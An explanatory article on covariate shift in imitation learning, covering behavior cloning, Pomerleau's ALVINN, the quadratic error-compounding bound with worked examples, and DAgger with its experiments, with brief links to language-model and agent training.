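# Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning and Training on the Learner's Own States

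## What is imitation learning, and why does a learner's own behavior change what it sees?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying someone who can already do it. It is mainly used for tasks, such as driving, that people can demonstrate but find hard to program by hand (Bagnell, 2015, *An Invitation to Imitation*). *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) surveys applications that include acrobatic model helicopters, knot-tying robots and AlphaGo, a Go program whose neural network first learned from recorded human games. Language models are another example, since much of their training consists of predicting text that people wrote.

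A system that copies an expert trains only on situations the expert encountered. Once it acts alone, its own choices help determine which situations come next, and a few small errors can lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Researchers treat this as a case of covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs a system trains on and the inputs it receives in use.

### The basic terms

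Suppose a car must follow a road using a single camera. A person drives it while a computer records the camera images and the steering, and a neural network then learns to steer from the images.

The network is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The *state* is the policy's input, here the current image, and the action is a steering angle. The person is the *expert* and the network is the *learner*. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of decisions in one run. At 25 images a second, a minute of driving takes 1,500 decisions. Bagnell advises against reading T too literally, because what matters is how long the effects of one mistake can last, which may be far shorter than the whole drive.

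The most direct way to train the network is *behavior cloning*. It treats the recording as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with images as inputs and the driver's steering as the correct answers. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, slightly simplified, behavior cloning picks the policy π that minimizes

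E[ℓ(s, π)], with states s drawn from d(expert).

Here ℓ is a loss, for instance 1 when the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 when it matches. E stands for the average, and d(expert) is the distribution of states that arise when the expert drives. But the expert will not be driving when the system is in use. The quantity that matters then is

E[ℓ(s, π)], with states s drawn from d(π),

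where d(π) is the distribution of states that arise when the learner drives. The two expressions differ only in where the states come from, but the second is much harder to minimize. The policy now appears in two places, because changing it changes both the answers and the questions. As Ross and colleagues point out, engineers usually cannot calculate d(π) in advance and can only sample it by letting the learner drive.

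### The feedback loop

Supervised learning normally assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that training and test examples are all drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. This is reasonable for a program that reads handwritten postcodes, because misreading one envelope doesn't change which envelope comes next.

Driving violates this assumption because successive images depend on one another, even with a human at the wheel, and, more damagingly, because the distribution of images changes with the policy. Bagnell gives a simplified example in which the only actions are "steer left" and "steer right". The learner picks the wrong one with some small probability ε. This puts the car a little off center, where the camera image differs from most of the training images. The learner is more likely to err again on an unusual image. Another error takes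 the car closer to the edge, where the learner has even less guidance from the demonstrations, and the car often ends up off the road.

Bagnell's example was a car in a racing video game, steered by a simple linear predictor, that averaged three or four failures per lap. He ruled out the usual explanations. A linear rule was adequate for the task. The predictor had not merely memorized its examples, since its error on held-out data, recordings set aside during training, was close to its training error. A very large training set did not help either. The held-out test did not reveal the problem because the held-out images also came from the human's driving. Low error on those images is evidence about how the policy behaves in the expert's states, but little evidence about how it behaves in the states it will reach by itself. Ross and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the expected number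 of mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon.

A policy's actions can affect its later inputs in two ways. In the car example so far, an action moves the vehicle, which changes the next image. But many policies also take their own previous action as an input, often to keep their behavior smooth. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this second way with a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a fraction of a second later, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly in the recordings. The network learns to rely on it and would look very accurate when tested on those recordings. But when the network drives and brakes once by mistake, that braking becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking.

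### What covariate shift means, and what it does not

In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) define covariate shift as the case where training and test inputs follow different distributions, but the distribution of outputs for any given input stays the same. They credit the term to Shimodaira (2000). In the driving case, the distribution of images changes while the correct steering for each image stays the same. A car one meter left of center should steer right both during the demonstrations and afterwards, but the recordings contain few images from that position.

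Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, but too few of them cover the situations where the learner needs them. The problem is different when the correct action itself changes. Suppose engineers train the car in France and then ship it to Britain. The car should now keep left where it was trained to keep right, so the old labels are wrong and training on more French driving would make matters worse.

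Statisticians usually correct for covariate shift by weighting each observation. Shimodaira's paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, concerns cases such as sample surveys, in which the people sampled differ from the population. For large samples, the weight should equal the ratio of how common such an input is in the population to how common it is in the sample. This correction is harder to apply to imitation learning because the learner's distribution of states depends on the policy still being trained, whereas a survey's population exists before the analysis begins. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem and propose running the learner in a simulator to get around it. Even then, weighting cannot help with a state that is missing from the demonstrations, because there is no example to weight.

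De Haan and colleagues (2019) attributed failures like the braking one to "causal misidentification" rather than covariate shift, meaning that the learner mistakes a correlate of the expert's action for its cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, so there was no hidden common cause. They argue that behavior cloning would recover the right policy given unlimited data covering all states and a policy class broad enough to contain the expert. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited policy class, which leads to errors concentrated in states that the learner's own actions make common. They accept that an unobserved cause would be a separate problem, which unlimited data would not fix.

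### ALVINN and the missing examples of steering back

The difficulty is nearly as old as neural-network driving. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van.

In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a human's driving. Each image was paired with the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The images showed the road in many positions and orientations, so the training included off-center views. The van then followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. In the same paper, Pomerleau wrote that he hoped to train the network on real images while a person drove. He warned that accurate driving would not be enough, because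 the network would also need examples of returning to the road center after a mistake.

Generating artificial roads took about six hours of computing time, and more complicated roads would have needed far more elaborate generators. Pomerleau therefore moved to live training, which he describes in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove at about four miles per hour while the network trained on the current camera image, with the person's current steering direction as the target. As expected, this created a problem because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the network would never train on situations that called for recovery. On a long straight stretch, the network could also forget what it had learned about curves.

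Pomerleau created the missing examples artificially. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to produce 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 meters to either side of its real position and pointed up to 6 degrees away from its real heading. The driver's steering was wrong for these altered views, so a simple steering model computed the direction that would cancel the added displacement and bring the van to the point the person had been steering toward. The original and its 14 variants then replaced 15 older examples in a training set of 200. To keep the set varied, Pomerleau removed old examples whose steering directions resembled those of the new ones. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed. A variant in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*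 used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction in steps of a quarter of a meter.

Neither paper compares training with and without the altered images, so any estimate of how much the images helped rests on Pomerleau's engineering judgment rather than measurement. The method also relied on favorable conditions. Pomerleau knew where the camera sat relative to the ground, so he could redraw the view from another position, and he could calculate the correct steering with basic geometry.

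The method also covered only the errors that Pomerleau had anticipated. He drew the shifts at random from a fixed range and did not measure where the network strayed. One network, trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had come to depend on the ditch, which was now on the left. This was also covariate shift, although it began when the van was turned around. Shifting the original images sideways could not have prepared the network for it.

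### From steering to text

A language model fits the same scheme. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The expert is the person or stronger model that wrote the training text.

For an agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, counting a whole turn as one action is often more convenient. The state is then the full history of text, actions and tool outputs. The choice of unit affects any result stated in terms of T, because the same run might contain 20,000 tokens but only 40 turns. The chance of an error will also be higher per turn than per token.

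In text generation, the second channel from the braking example always operates, because every token the model writes becomes part of its next input. During training on fixed text, the model sees only the expert's preceding tokens, but in use more and more of them are its own. Ross and colleagues cite a construction by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a predictor trains with the previous correct output as its input and then runs on its own outputs. For small error rates, its expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the sequence length. The example is deliberately unfavorable and predates modern language models, so it shows that the mechanism can occur in sequence prediction but not how often it does.

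Suppose a coding agent learned from transcripts in which skilled programmers open the right file, make the right edit and see the tests pass. Working alone, it edits the wrong file, and the tests return an error message unlike anything in the transcripts. The agent is now in the same position as the van at the edge of the road. It should undo the edit, as the programmers would have, but they never needed to, so the transcripts don't show that response.

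The analogy is imperfect in at least two ways. Engineers can plant errors in a transcript, but they have no equivalent of the geometry Pomerleau used to generate realistic mistakes with correct repairs. On the other hand, a modern language model has far more general knowledge to use in an unfamiliar state than ALVINN had with its five hidden units, and the text it first trained on includes many people making mistakes and fixing them.

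### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are *on-policy* when they come from states that the learner's current policy reaches, and *off-policy* when they come from states that another policy reaches. Expert demonstrations are off-policy for the learner. Pomerleau's altered images were also off-policy, strictly speaking, because they represented his estimate of where the network might go. The definition depends on who reached the state, regardless of who supplies the correct action there. In DAgger, the classic remedy for covariate shift in imitation learning, the learner chooses the actions and the expert labels the states it visits.

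Two common ways of training language models differ on this point. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model further on a fixed set of examples, raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. When an expert wrote the examples, SFT is behavior cloning, and every state in the training data is one the expert reached.

In *outcome-reward reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task and receives a reward based on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model therefore trains on the states its own actions lead to, including those that follow its mistakes, but the reward does not show which action was wrong or what an expert would have done instead.

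## Why can small errors grow with the square of the horizon?

A held-out test on recorded demonstrations measures how often a policy errs in the expert's states, but not how much those errors add to the total cost once the policy acts alone. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this extra cost is at most the error rate times the square of the horizon. Later papers call this growth "error compounding".

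### The theorem

Suppose that each decision carries a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for every moment the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. Write J(π) for the average total cost when policy π makes all T decisions, and π* for the expert. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that arise when the expert is in control. In the notation of Ross and colleagues, the theorem is

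J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound holds even if the expert is poor, because the theorem only compares the two policies. If the expert sometimes leaves the road, the learner may do so equally often and incur up to T²ε in additional loss.

Because the limit grows with T², guaranteeing a small extra cost requires a very low error rate. The minute of driving in the previous section had 1,500 decisions, so T² is 2.25 million. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 1, the learner would need an error rate no higher than one in 2.25 million images. If the limit grew with T instead, one in 1,500 would be low enough.

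### Why the limit holds

While the expert drives for T steps, we can compare its action at each state with the one the learner's policy would have chosen. The two disagree with average probability ε per step, so the expected number of disagreements is Tε. The probability of at least one disagreement cannot exceed the expected number, so it is at most Tε. This is called a union bound, and it holds even when errors come in clusters.

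When the learner drives under the same conditions, it takes the same actions as the expert, and so passes through the same states, until their first disagreement. The chance that it ever leaves the expert's path is therefore also at most Tε.

If the learner never leaves the expert's path, its cost equals the expert's. If it does leave, its total cost can exceed the expert's by at most T, since it makes only T decisions and each costs at most 1. The chance of leaving is at most Tε, so the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

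The two factors of T arise because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a mistake and leaves more time for each mistake to do damage. The proof assumes the worst once the learner leaves the expert's path, because ε measures error only on the expert's states and covariate shift can take the learner to others.

The second factor also depends on how the task is scored. Suppose the task is scored only at the end, with 0 for success and 1 for failure. Leaving the path then adds at most 1 to the score, and the same argument shows that the chance of failure is at most Tε. This chance can still become large on a long task, but it does not grow with the square of the horizon.

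Janson (2024), in the Harvard lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, derives T²ε differently. His proof also follows the expert's run, but at each state it compares two continuations. In the first, the expert takes the next action and the learner takes all later ones. In the second, the learner takes every action from that state on. The gaps between these continuations add up to the whole difference between expert and learner. Each gap is zero where the two policies agree and at most T where they disagree, and the expected number of disagreements is Tε, so the expected difference is at most T²ε. A single disagreement can add as much as T because the learner has to deal with the consequences without the expert.

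Both arguments assume an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to experts that choose among actions at random. The limit keeps the same form, but the total variation distance replaces the chance of a mismatch. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two policies give each action.

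### A toy road

In a small example, the expert drives along a road of T steps and never incurs a cost. The learner makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at each step, and every step from its first mistake onward costs 1.

The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs T − t + 1, the number of steps left including the current one. Rajaraman and colleagues use the same calculation as an informal explanation of the theorem. Adding up over all steps gives

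expected cost = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε.

For comparison, suppose the learner recovers from each mistake immediately, so that a mistake costs 1 and has no further effect. The expected cost is then Tε.

| Horizon T | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected cost without recovery | Expected cost with immediate recovery | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
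| 1,000 | 63.2% | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9,001 | 10 | 100,000 |

If the learner recovers immediately from each mistake, its total error grows in proportion to the length of the road, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the error by 10. Without recovery, the same increase multiplies it by about 75.

Lengthening the run from 100 to 1,000 steps multiplies the average cost by about 75, whereas a strict square law would multiply it by 100. The increase is smaller because the cost of a run cannot exceed T, and at 1,000 steps the average is already more than a third of that maximum. At 100 steps, few runs contain any mistake, so extra steps raise the chance of one almost in proportion. At 1,000 steps, many of the later mistakes would fall in runs that have already gone wrong, where they add nothing to the cost. The chance of at least one mistake therefore rises only 6.6-fold,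 from 9.5% to 63.2%. The average cost of a run that goes wrong rises a little more than elevenfold, from 51 to 583, and multiplying these two increases gives the factor of about 75.

The cost rises only about 24-fold when the horizon grows from 1,000 steps to 10,000. Growth is quadratic only for horizons well below 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps here. Far beyond that point, the learner spends most of nearly every run off the road, and the cost can grow only in proportion to T. T²ε is then larger than any cost the learner could incur, so Rajaraman and colleagues write the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε.

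In this example, a mistake does not make the learner less accurate. In Bagnell's racing game, unfamiliar images made further errors more likely, but quadratic growth can occur without that effect if the consequences of one mistake last.

### Examples that reach the limit

At short horizons, the accumulated error on the toy road is about half of T²ε, because mistakes fall evenly along the road and the average one leaves half of it remaining. Several examples show that a better proof could not lower the general bound further, such as to something proportional to T.

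Ross and colleagues report the one from the original paper. In Ross and Bagnell's example, the learner's expected cost is

J(π) = (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε.

The learner incurs the same cost as the expert with probability 1 − εT, and the largest possible cost, T, with probability εT. If the expert's cost is zero, the learner's expected cost is exactly T²ε, so no smaller bound can hold for every task.

Janson gives a version with three states, using rewards instead of costs. In the starting state, one action leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a bad state that gives no reward. The expert always goes to the good state and stays there. The learner chooses wrongly in the starting state with probability Tε and behaves perfectly in the good state. Averaged over the T steps of the expert's run, its error rate is Tε/T = ε, as required. But all of its errors come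 at the first step, where a mistake loses the most reward, and its expected loss is εT(T − 1).

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this cost is 9.9, compared with 4.9 on the toy road and a limit of 10. With T = 1,000, the chance of a wrong first step reaches 100%. The learner then agrees with the expert on 99.9% of the expert's states but earns nothing in any run. Janson notes that the learner's action in the bad state is also wrong, but this error does not count toward ε because the expert never visits that state. An engineer who tabulated errors by time step would notice the problem at the start of the run, but could miss it by looking only at the average.

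The third example is Kääriäinen's (2006) sequence predictor, which has to run on its own outputs. Ross and colleagues give its expected number of mistakes over a sequence of length T as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

A simple sequence of alternating 0s and 1s produces exactly this number. The predictor has learned to output the opposite of the previous symbol, but it fails to do so with probability ε. After one failure, every output is wrong until another failure puts the predictor back in step with the correct sequence, even though each of these wrong outputs is the right response to the input it received.

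With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes at T = 100 and 284 at T = 1,000. The result at T = 1,000 is lower than the toy road's 368 because a second failure can cancel the first. On very long sequences, about half of the outputs are wrong. For small ε, the number of mistakes is close to half of T²ε, so it grows with the square of T, as the limit does, but with half the constant.

The square also appears in tasks that have no fixed end. Researchers usually discount these tasks, multiplying the weight of each successive step by a number γ slightly below 1. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved a limit that grows with the square of this effective horizon and constructed a worst case in which the square is unavoidable. They measure error differently, by the Kullback–Leibler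 divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, and their limit depends on its square root. The lecture slides *Introduction to Imitation Learning & the Behavior Cloning Algorithm* discount the three-state example and obtain a loss of εγ/(1 − γ)², which is again 9.9 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem bounds the worst case. The two versions of the toy road have the same ε and T, and both stay within the bound, but at 1,000 steps the total cost is 368 in one and 1 in the other. An engineer who knows only that a cloned policy has an error rate of 0.001 therefore can't tell whether its total cost will grow quadratically.

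The two roads differ in whether the learner recovers from a mistake. To recover, the task must allow a correction and the learner must know how to make it. The analysis of DAgger formalizes the first requirement as a condition called recoverability. Pomerleau's altered camera images were meant to teach the learner the correction. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) names two natural ways to avoid quadratic growth, which are to assume more about the structure of the task or to change how the learner obtains its data. DAgger does the latter.

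The theorem also counts any difference between the learner's action and the expert's as an error. This suits discrete choices, such as steering left or right, or choosing one token over another. It is a poor fit for a steering angle, because a network will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. ε would be close to 1 even for an excellent driver, making the limit useless. An analysis of continuous actions needs to account for how far the learner's action is from the expert's and how the system responds to small deviations.

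The largest gap is that the theorem takes the error rate ε as given and leaves open how many demonstrations are needed to reach it. The toy calculation held ε at 0.001 while the road grew from 100 steps to 1,000, but training need not produce the same error rate at both lengths. A demonstration of a longer task also contains more labeled decisions. If ε fell in proportion to 1/T, T²ε would grow only in proportion to T.

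Ross and Bagnell's example assumes a policy that errs with probability ε, whether or not behavior cloning would produce one. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning has no loss on this example after a single demonstration. The same is true of Janson's three states if the learner copies what it has seen, because one run of the expert shows the correct action in both of the states the expert ever visits. These examples establish that no better limit follows from ε and T alone. Whether behavior cloning's loss must grow quadratically with T depends on how quickly ε falls as demonstrations accumulate, which later work analyzes directly.

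## How does DAgger correct a learner on its own states?

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) has the expert label the states the learner reaches, then adds them to the training data. Ross and colleagues introduced the method and proved that if the expert can recover from any mistake with little added loss, the learner's extra loss grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

### The algorithm

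1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy π₁.
2. In round i, run the task one or more times. At each step, the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner's current policy πᵢ chooses it.
3. Record every state these runs reach. Pair each one with the action the expert would take there, even if the learner did something else.
4. Add the new pairs to those from all earlier rounds.
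5. Train the next policy, πᵢ₊₁, on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
6. After N rounds, test the policies on new runs and keep the best one.

Engineers usually set β₁ to 1, so the expert controls the whole first round and the first policy is trained by behavior cloning. In the simplest version, β is 0 in every later round. Suppose the network steers in the second round and the car drifts to the right. A person watching the camera images turns a second steering wheel to the left, and the computer records this turn but does not use it to steer the car. The dataset now contains a view from the right side of the road labeled "steer left". Unlike Pomerleau, the engineer does not have to guess which off-center views to include.

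Early policies train on little data and may reach states that later policies will never visit. The weight β lets the expert act part of the time, which keeps the runs closer to useful states. One option is to set βᵢ = p^(i−1) for some p below 1, so that the expert's share shrinks by a constant factor each round. The theory requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero. On a long task, even a small β leaves some of the expert's actions in nearly every run. With β = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the chance that the expert never acts in a run is about 1 in 23,000.

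### Forward training and SMILe

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two methods that train a learner on states it reaches itself. One of them, forward training, uses a separate policy for each time step. The engineer trains a policy for step 1 on the task's starting states, runs it for one step, trains a policy for step 2 on the expert's actions in the resulting states, and so on up to step T. Each policy trains on the distribution of states it will face in use, so there is no covariate shift. But a minute of driving at 25 images a second would need 1,500 policies, trained one after another. The engineer also cannot stop early, because the remaining steps would have no policy.

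SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) builds one controller that picks at random among several policies at every step. At first the controller always follows the expert. In each round, the engineer trains a new policy on the states the current controller reaches, then moves a small fraction α of the expert's remaining probability to the new policy. After n rounds the expert's share is (1 − α)ⁿ. At the end, the engineer removes the expert and scales up the other shares so they sum to 1.

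The engineer can stop SMILe after any round, but its guarantee requires roughly T² log T rounds, which is more than 16 million for T = 1,500, ignoring constants. The finished controller also keeps using its weakest policies. The 2011 experiments used α = 0.1 and 20 rounds. With those settings, the first policy still chooses about 11% of the actions, although it was trained only on the expert's states, while the newest policy chooses about 1.5%. DAgger avoids this by training a single policy on the combined data from all rounds.

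### What one wrong action can cost

In the T²ε theorem, ε was the learner's error rate on the expert's states. Here we instead let ε be its error rate on the states it reaches itself. To bound the total cost, we also need to know how much one error can add to it.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost from state s to the end of the task if someone takes action a there and the expert makes every later decision. The *recoverability* of the task, μ, is the smallest number for which

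Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) ≤ μ

for every action a in every state the learner can reach. It is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always bring the car back to the center within a few steps, μ is small however long the road is. If a wrong turn puts the car in a ditch that nobody can drive out of, μ is of order T. With this definition,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μTε.

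The proof compares T + 1 versions of the run, numbered from 0 to T. In version t, the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. Version 0 is the expert's run and version T is the learner's, so the difference in cost between expert and learner is the sum of the differences between neighboring versions.

The learner makes the first t − 1 decisions in both version t − 1 and version t, so both reach step t with the same distribution of states. At step t, the expert chooses in version t − 1 and the learner chooses in version t, after which the expert finishes both. The expected costs are equal if the two choices agree, and the learner's choice adds at most μ if they differ, so version t's expected cost exceeds version t − 1's by at most μ times the chance of a disagreement at step t. These chances add up to Tε over all T steps, so the learner's extra cost is at most μTε.

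Janson's proof of the T²ε limit uses the opposite order, in which the learner finishes the run, so it has a factor of T where this one has μ.

This version of μ suits discrete actions. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) defines μ so that an action's extra cost is at most μ times its loss. An angle close to the expert's has a small loss, so it can add only a small cost.

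### No-regret learning

The limit μTε is useful only if training can make the error rate small on the learner's own states, which change whenever the policy changes. Ross and colleagues solved this problem with results from online learning, the study of repeated decisions where the loss becomes known only after each decision.

A guessing game from the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) illustrates no-regret learning. In each round, a player guesses a number x between 0 and 1, an opponent reveals a number y, and the player loses (x − y)². The player's *regret* is their total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed guess in hindsight. A strategy is *no-regret* if its average regret per round goes to zero as the game continues, whatever numbers the opponent picks.

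*Follow-the-Leader* is a strategy that always makes the choice that would have done best in all the previous rounds. In this game, that choice is the average of the opponent's numbers so far. After n rounds, another number can move the average by at most 1/(n + 1), so the guesses settle down even against a hostile opponent. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) proves that total regret over N rounds is at most

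(2L²/c)(1 + ln N),

where L is the steepest slope of the loss and c measures how sharply the loss curves. Both equal 2 in the guessing game. Total regret is then at most 22 after 100 rounds and 32 after 1,000, so the limit on average regret falls from 0.22 to 0.03 per round.

The loss must be curved because Follow-the-Leader's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when the loss is linear, as *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes. Suppose the player chooses x between −1 and 1, and the loss is x/2 in the first round and then alternates between −x and x. Follow-the-Leader jumps back and forth between −1 and 1 and loses 1 in every round after the first, while a player who always chose 0 would lose nothing. The DAgger theorem therefore assumes a *strongly convex* loss, which curves upward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola.

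### The guarantee

DAgger is Follow-the-Leader with policies instead of numbers. In round i, the learner chooses a policy πᵢ, and the loss ℓᵢ(π) is the average loss of a policy π on the states from that round. Training on all the data so far selects the policy with the lowest total loss over those rounds. The learner's choice of policy affects the states and therefore the loss it faces, but the regret bound still applies because it holds for any sequence of strongly convex losses.

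Define ε_N as the lowest average loss that any single policy in the learner's class could achieve on the states from all N rounds:

ε_N = the minimum over π of [ℓ₁(π) + … + ℓ_N(π)]/N.

By the definition of regret, the average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) over the rounds equals ε_N plus the average regret. When the learner acts alone, ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the loss of πᵢ on the states it reached, and behavior cloning fails to control this loss. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so its loss on its own states is at most ε_N plus the average regret. Rounds in which the expert takes some of the actions add a penalty, which also vanishes as N grows if β shrinks quickly enough.

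Average regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. After about μT rounds, ignoring logarithms, it is around 1/(μT), and it contributes only a constant when we multiply by μT. At least one of the policies therefore satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μTε_N + a constant.

For this last step, the loss must be at least as large as the chance of disagreeing with the expert. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last one, so the algorithm's final test matters. The guarantee also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the paper's proof requires on the order of μ²T² rounds, although Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis could make the dependence on T nearly linear.

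### The toy road again

On the toy road, a learner that errs with probability 0.001 per step and never recovers has an expected cost of 368 over 1,000 steps. Whether DAgger can help depends on why the learner never recovers.

Suppose the expert could steer back immediately from any position. A wrong action then adds 1 to the total cost, so μ = 1. The cloned learner stays off the road only because no demonstration showed it how to return. Its error rate is 0.001 on the expert's states but 0.368 on its own, and using the second rate for ε gives μTε = 368. DAgger collects the off-road states and the expert's steering for them. If the learner's error rate falls to 0.001 in those states too, its expected cost falls to 1.

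Suppose instead that the first mistake puts the car in a ditch that nobody could drive out of. An error at the first step then costs 1,000, so μ = 1,000 and μTε is again T²ε. Labels collected in the ditch are useless because no action there makes a difference. The expected cost stays at 368 unless the learner makes fewer errors while still on the road.

| After a mistake | μ | Expected cost of the cloned learner | Expected cost after DAgger, with errors at 0.001 | μTε for ε = 0.001 |
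|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert could return at once | 1 | 368 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody could return | 1,000 | 368 | 368 | 1,000 |

Many tasks lie between the two. If the expert needed ten steps to return, at a cost of 1 each, μ and the limit would both be 10.

A better proof could not remove the problem of irreversible mistakes. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that when μ is of order T, an error rate of κ in a single state can produce an extra cost of order κT², even if an expert can label the learner's states on request. To keep the cost linear in T, the learner's error rate would have to fall as the task got longer.

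The guarantee is also weak when ε_N is large. The states that DAgger collects are more varied than the expert's, and one policy has to fit them all. A linear steering rule might be accurate near the center of the road but unable to also fit the sharp corrections needed near the edge. More labels would not help, because ε_N is already the loss of the best policy in the class. The same problem arises if the expert relies on information the learner lacks, since the expert may act differently in two states that look identical to the learner.

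DAgger can still outperform cloning when ε_N is somewhat larger than the cloned learner's error rate. If the best policy on the toy road had an error rate of 0.01 over all the collected states, ten times the cloned learner's rate on the expert's path, the limit for μ = 1 would be 10, compared with the cloned learner's expected cost of 368.

### Three experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task.

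In Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, the learner steered a kart at fixed speed around a track floating in space. If the kart fell off, the game put it back in the center of the track. The learner was a linear rule that set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. A human expert supplied the correct joystick positions. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labeled images.

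Extra laps by the expert did not reduce the cloned learner's falls, because most of those laps looked alike and contained no recoveries. SMILe's controller still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Each method had the same amount of training data, so DAgger's advantage came from which states the expert labeled. Fifteen rounds is far fewer than one would expect from the theorem for a lap of 1,000 decisions.

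In Super Mario Bros., the learner had to run and jump through randomly generated stages, avoiding enemies and gaps, within 60 seconds. It decided five times a second whether to press each of four buttons. Each button had its own linear classifier, which used 27,152 yes-or-no features of the game. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could simulate the result of any action. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labeled states. The score was the average distance covered per stage, and each stage was roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

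The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. More demonstrations did not fix this. DAgger's player also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then labeled those states and the player learned to jump free. It reached 2,980 units when the expert acted only in the first round and 3,030 when β halved each round. DAgger beat SMILe and every tested setting of SEARN, a related method published by Hal Daumé III and colleagues in 2009. Its player still covered only about 70% of an average stage.

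Ross and colleagues suggest that halving β helped slightly because the expert sometimes freed a stuck Mario, so the early data included more than repeated examples of the same obstacle. Too much help from the expert slowed learning. When β shrank by only 10% per round, the expert still chose about one action in seven in round 20, and the score was still rising when the experiment ended.

The handwriting task used about 6,600 words, split into ten parts. Each part was the test set once, with the other nine used for training. A linear classifier predicted the letters of each word from left to right, using the image of the current letter and its own guess for the previous one. Classifying each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter as an input, the equivalent of behavior cloning, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger trained the classifier with its own previous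 guesses as inputs and reached 85.5%.

The gain is small, and errors had little room to compound. The words averaged about eight letters, and only 26 of the classifier's 154 inputs depended on its previous guess. A wrong guess also did not change the correct answer for the next letter, so a mistake added only 1 to the total error if the expert then took over, and μ is therefore at most 1.

The experiments are good evidence that labels on the learner's own states can fix mistakes that more demonstrations do not, but they are less informative about large neural networks. The linear models in the two games included a penalty on large weights, which made their training losses strongly convex, as the theorem assumes. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem's guarantee does not directly apply.

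### What the expert has to provide

DAgger needs an expert who can give the correct action in any state while an imperfect learner is in control. Such an expert was easy to provide in two of the three experiments. The planning program could label any situation in the Mario game, and the handwriting dataset already included the correct letters.

Labeling is harder for a human expert. In the kart game, 15 laps took about 50 minutes and needed a steering label every fifth of a second. People normally steer by turning the wheel a little, seeing how the car responds and adjusting, but the expert can't do this because their steering has no effect while the learner drives. Spencer and colleagues consider this kind of labeling impractical in many settings because it requires fast, mentally demanding control inputs without that feedback.

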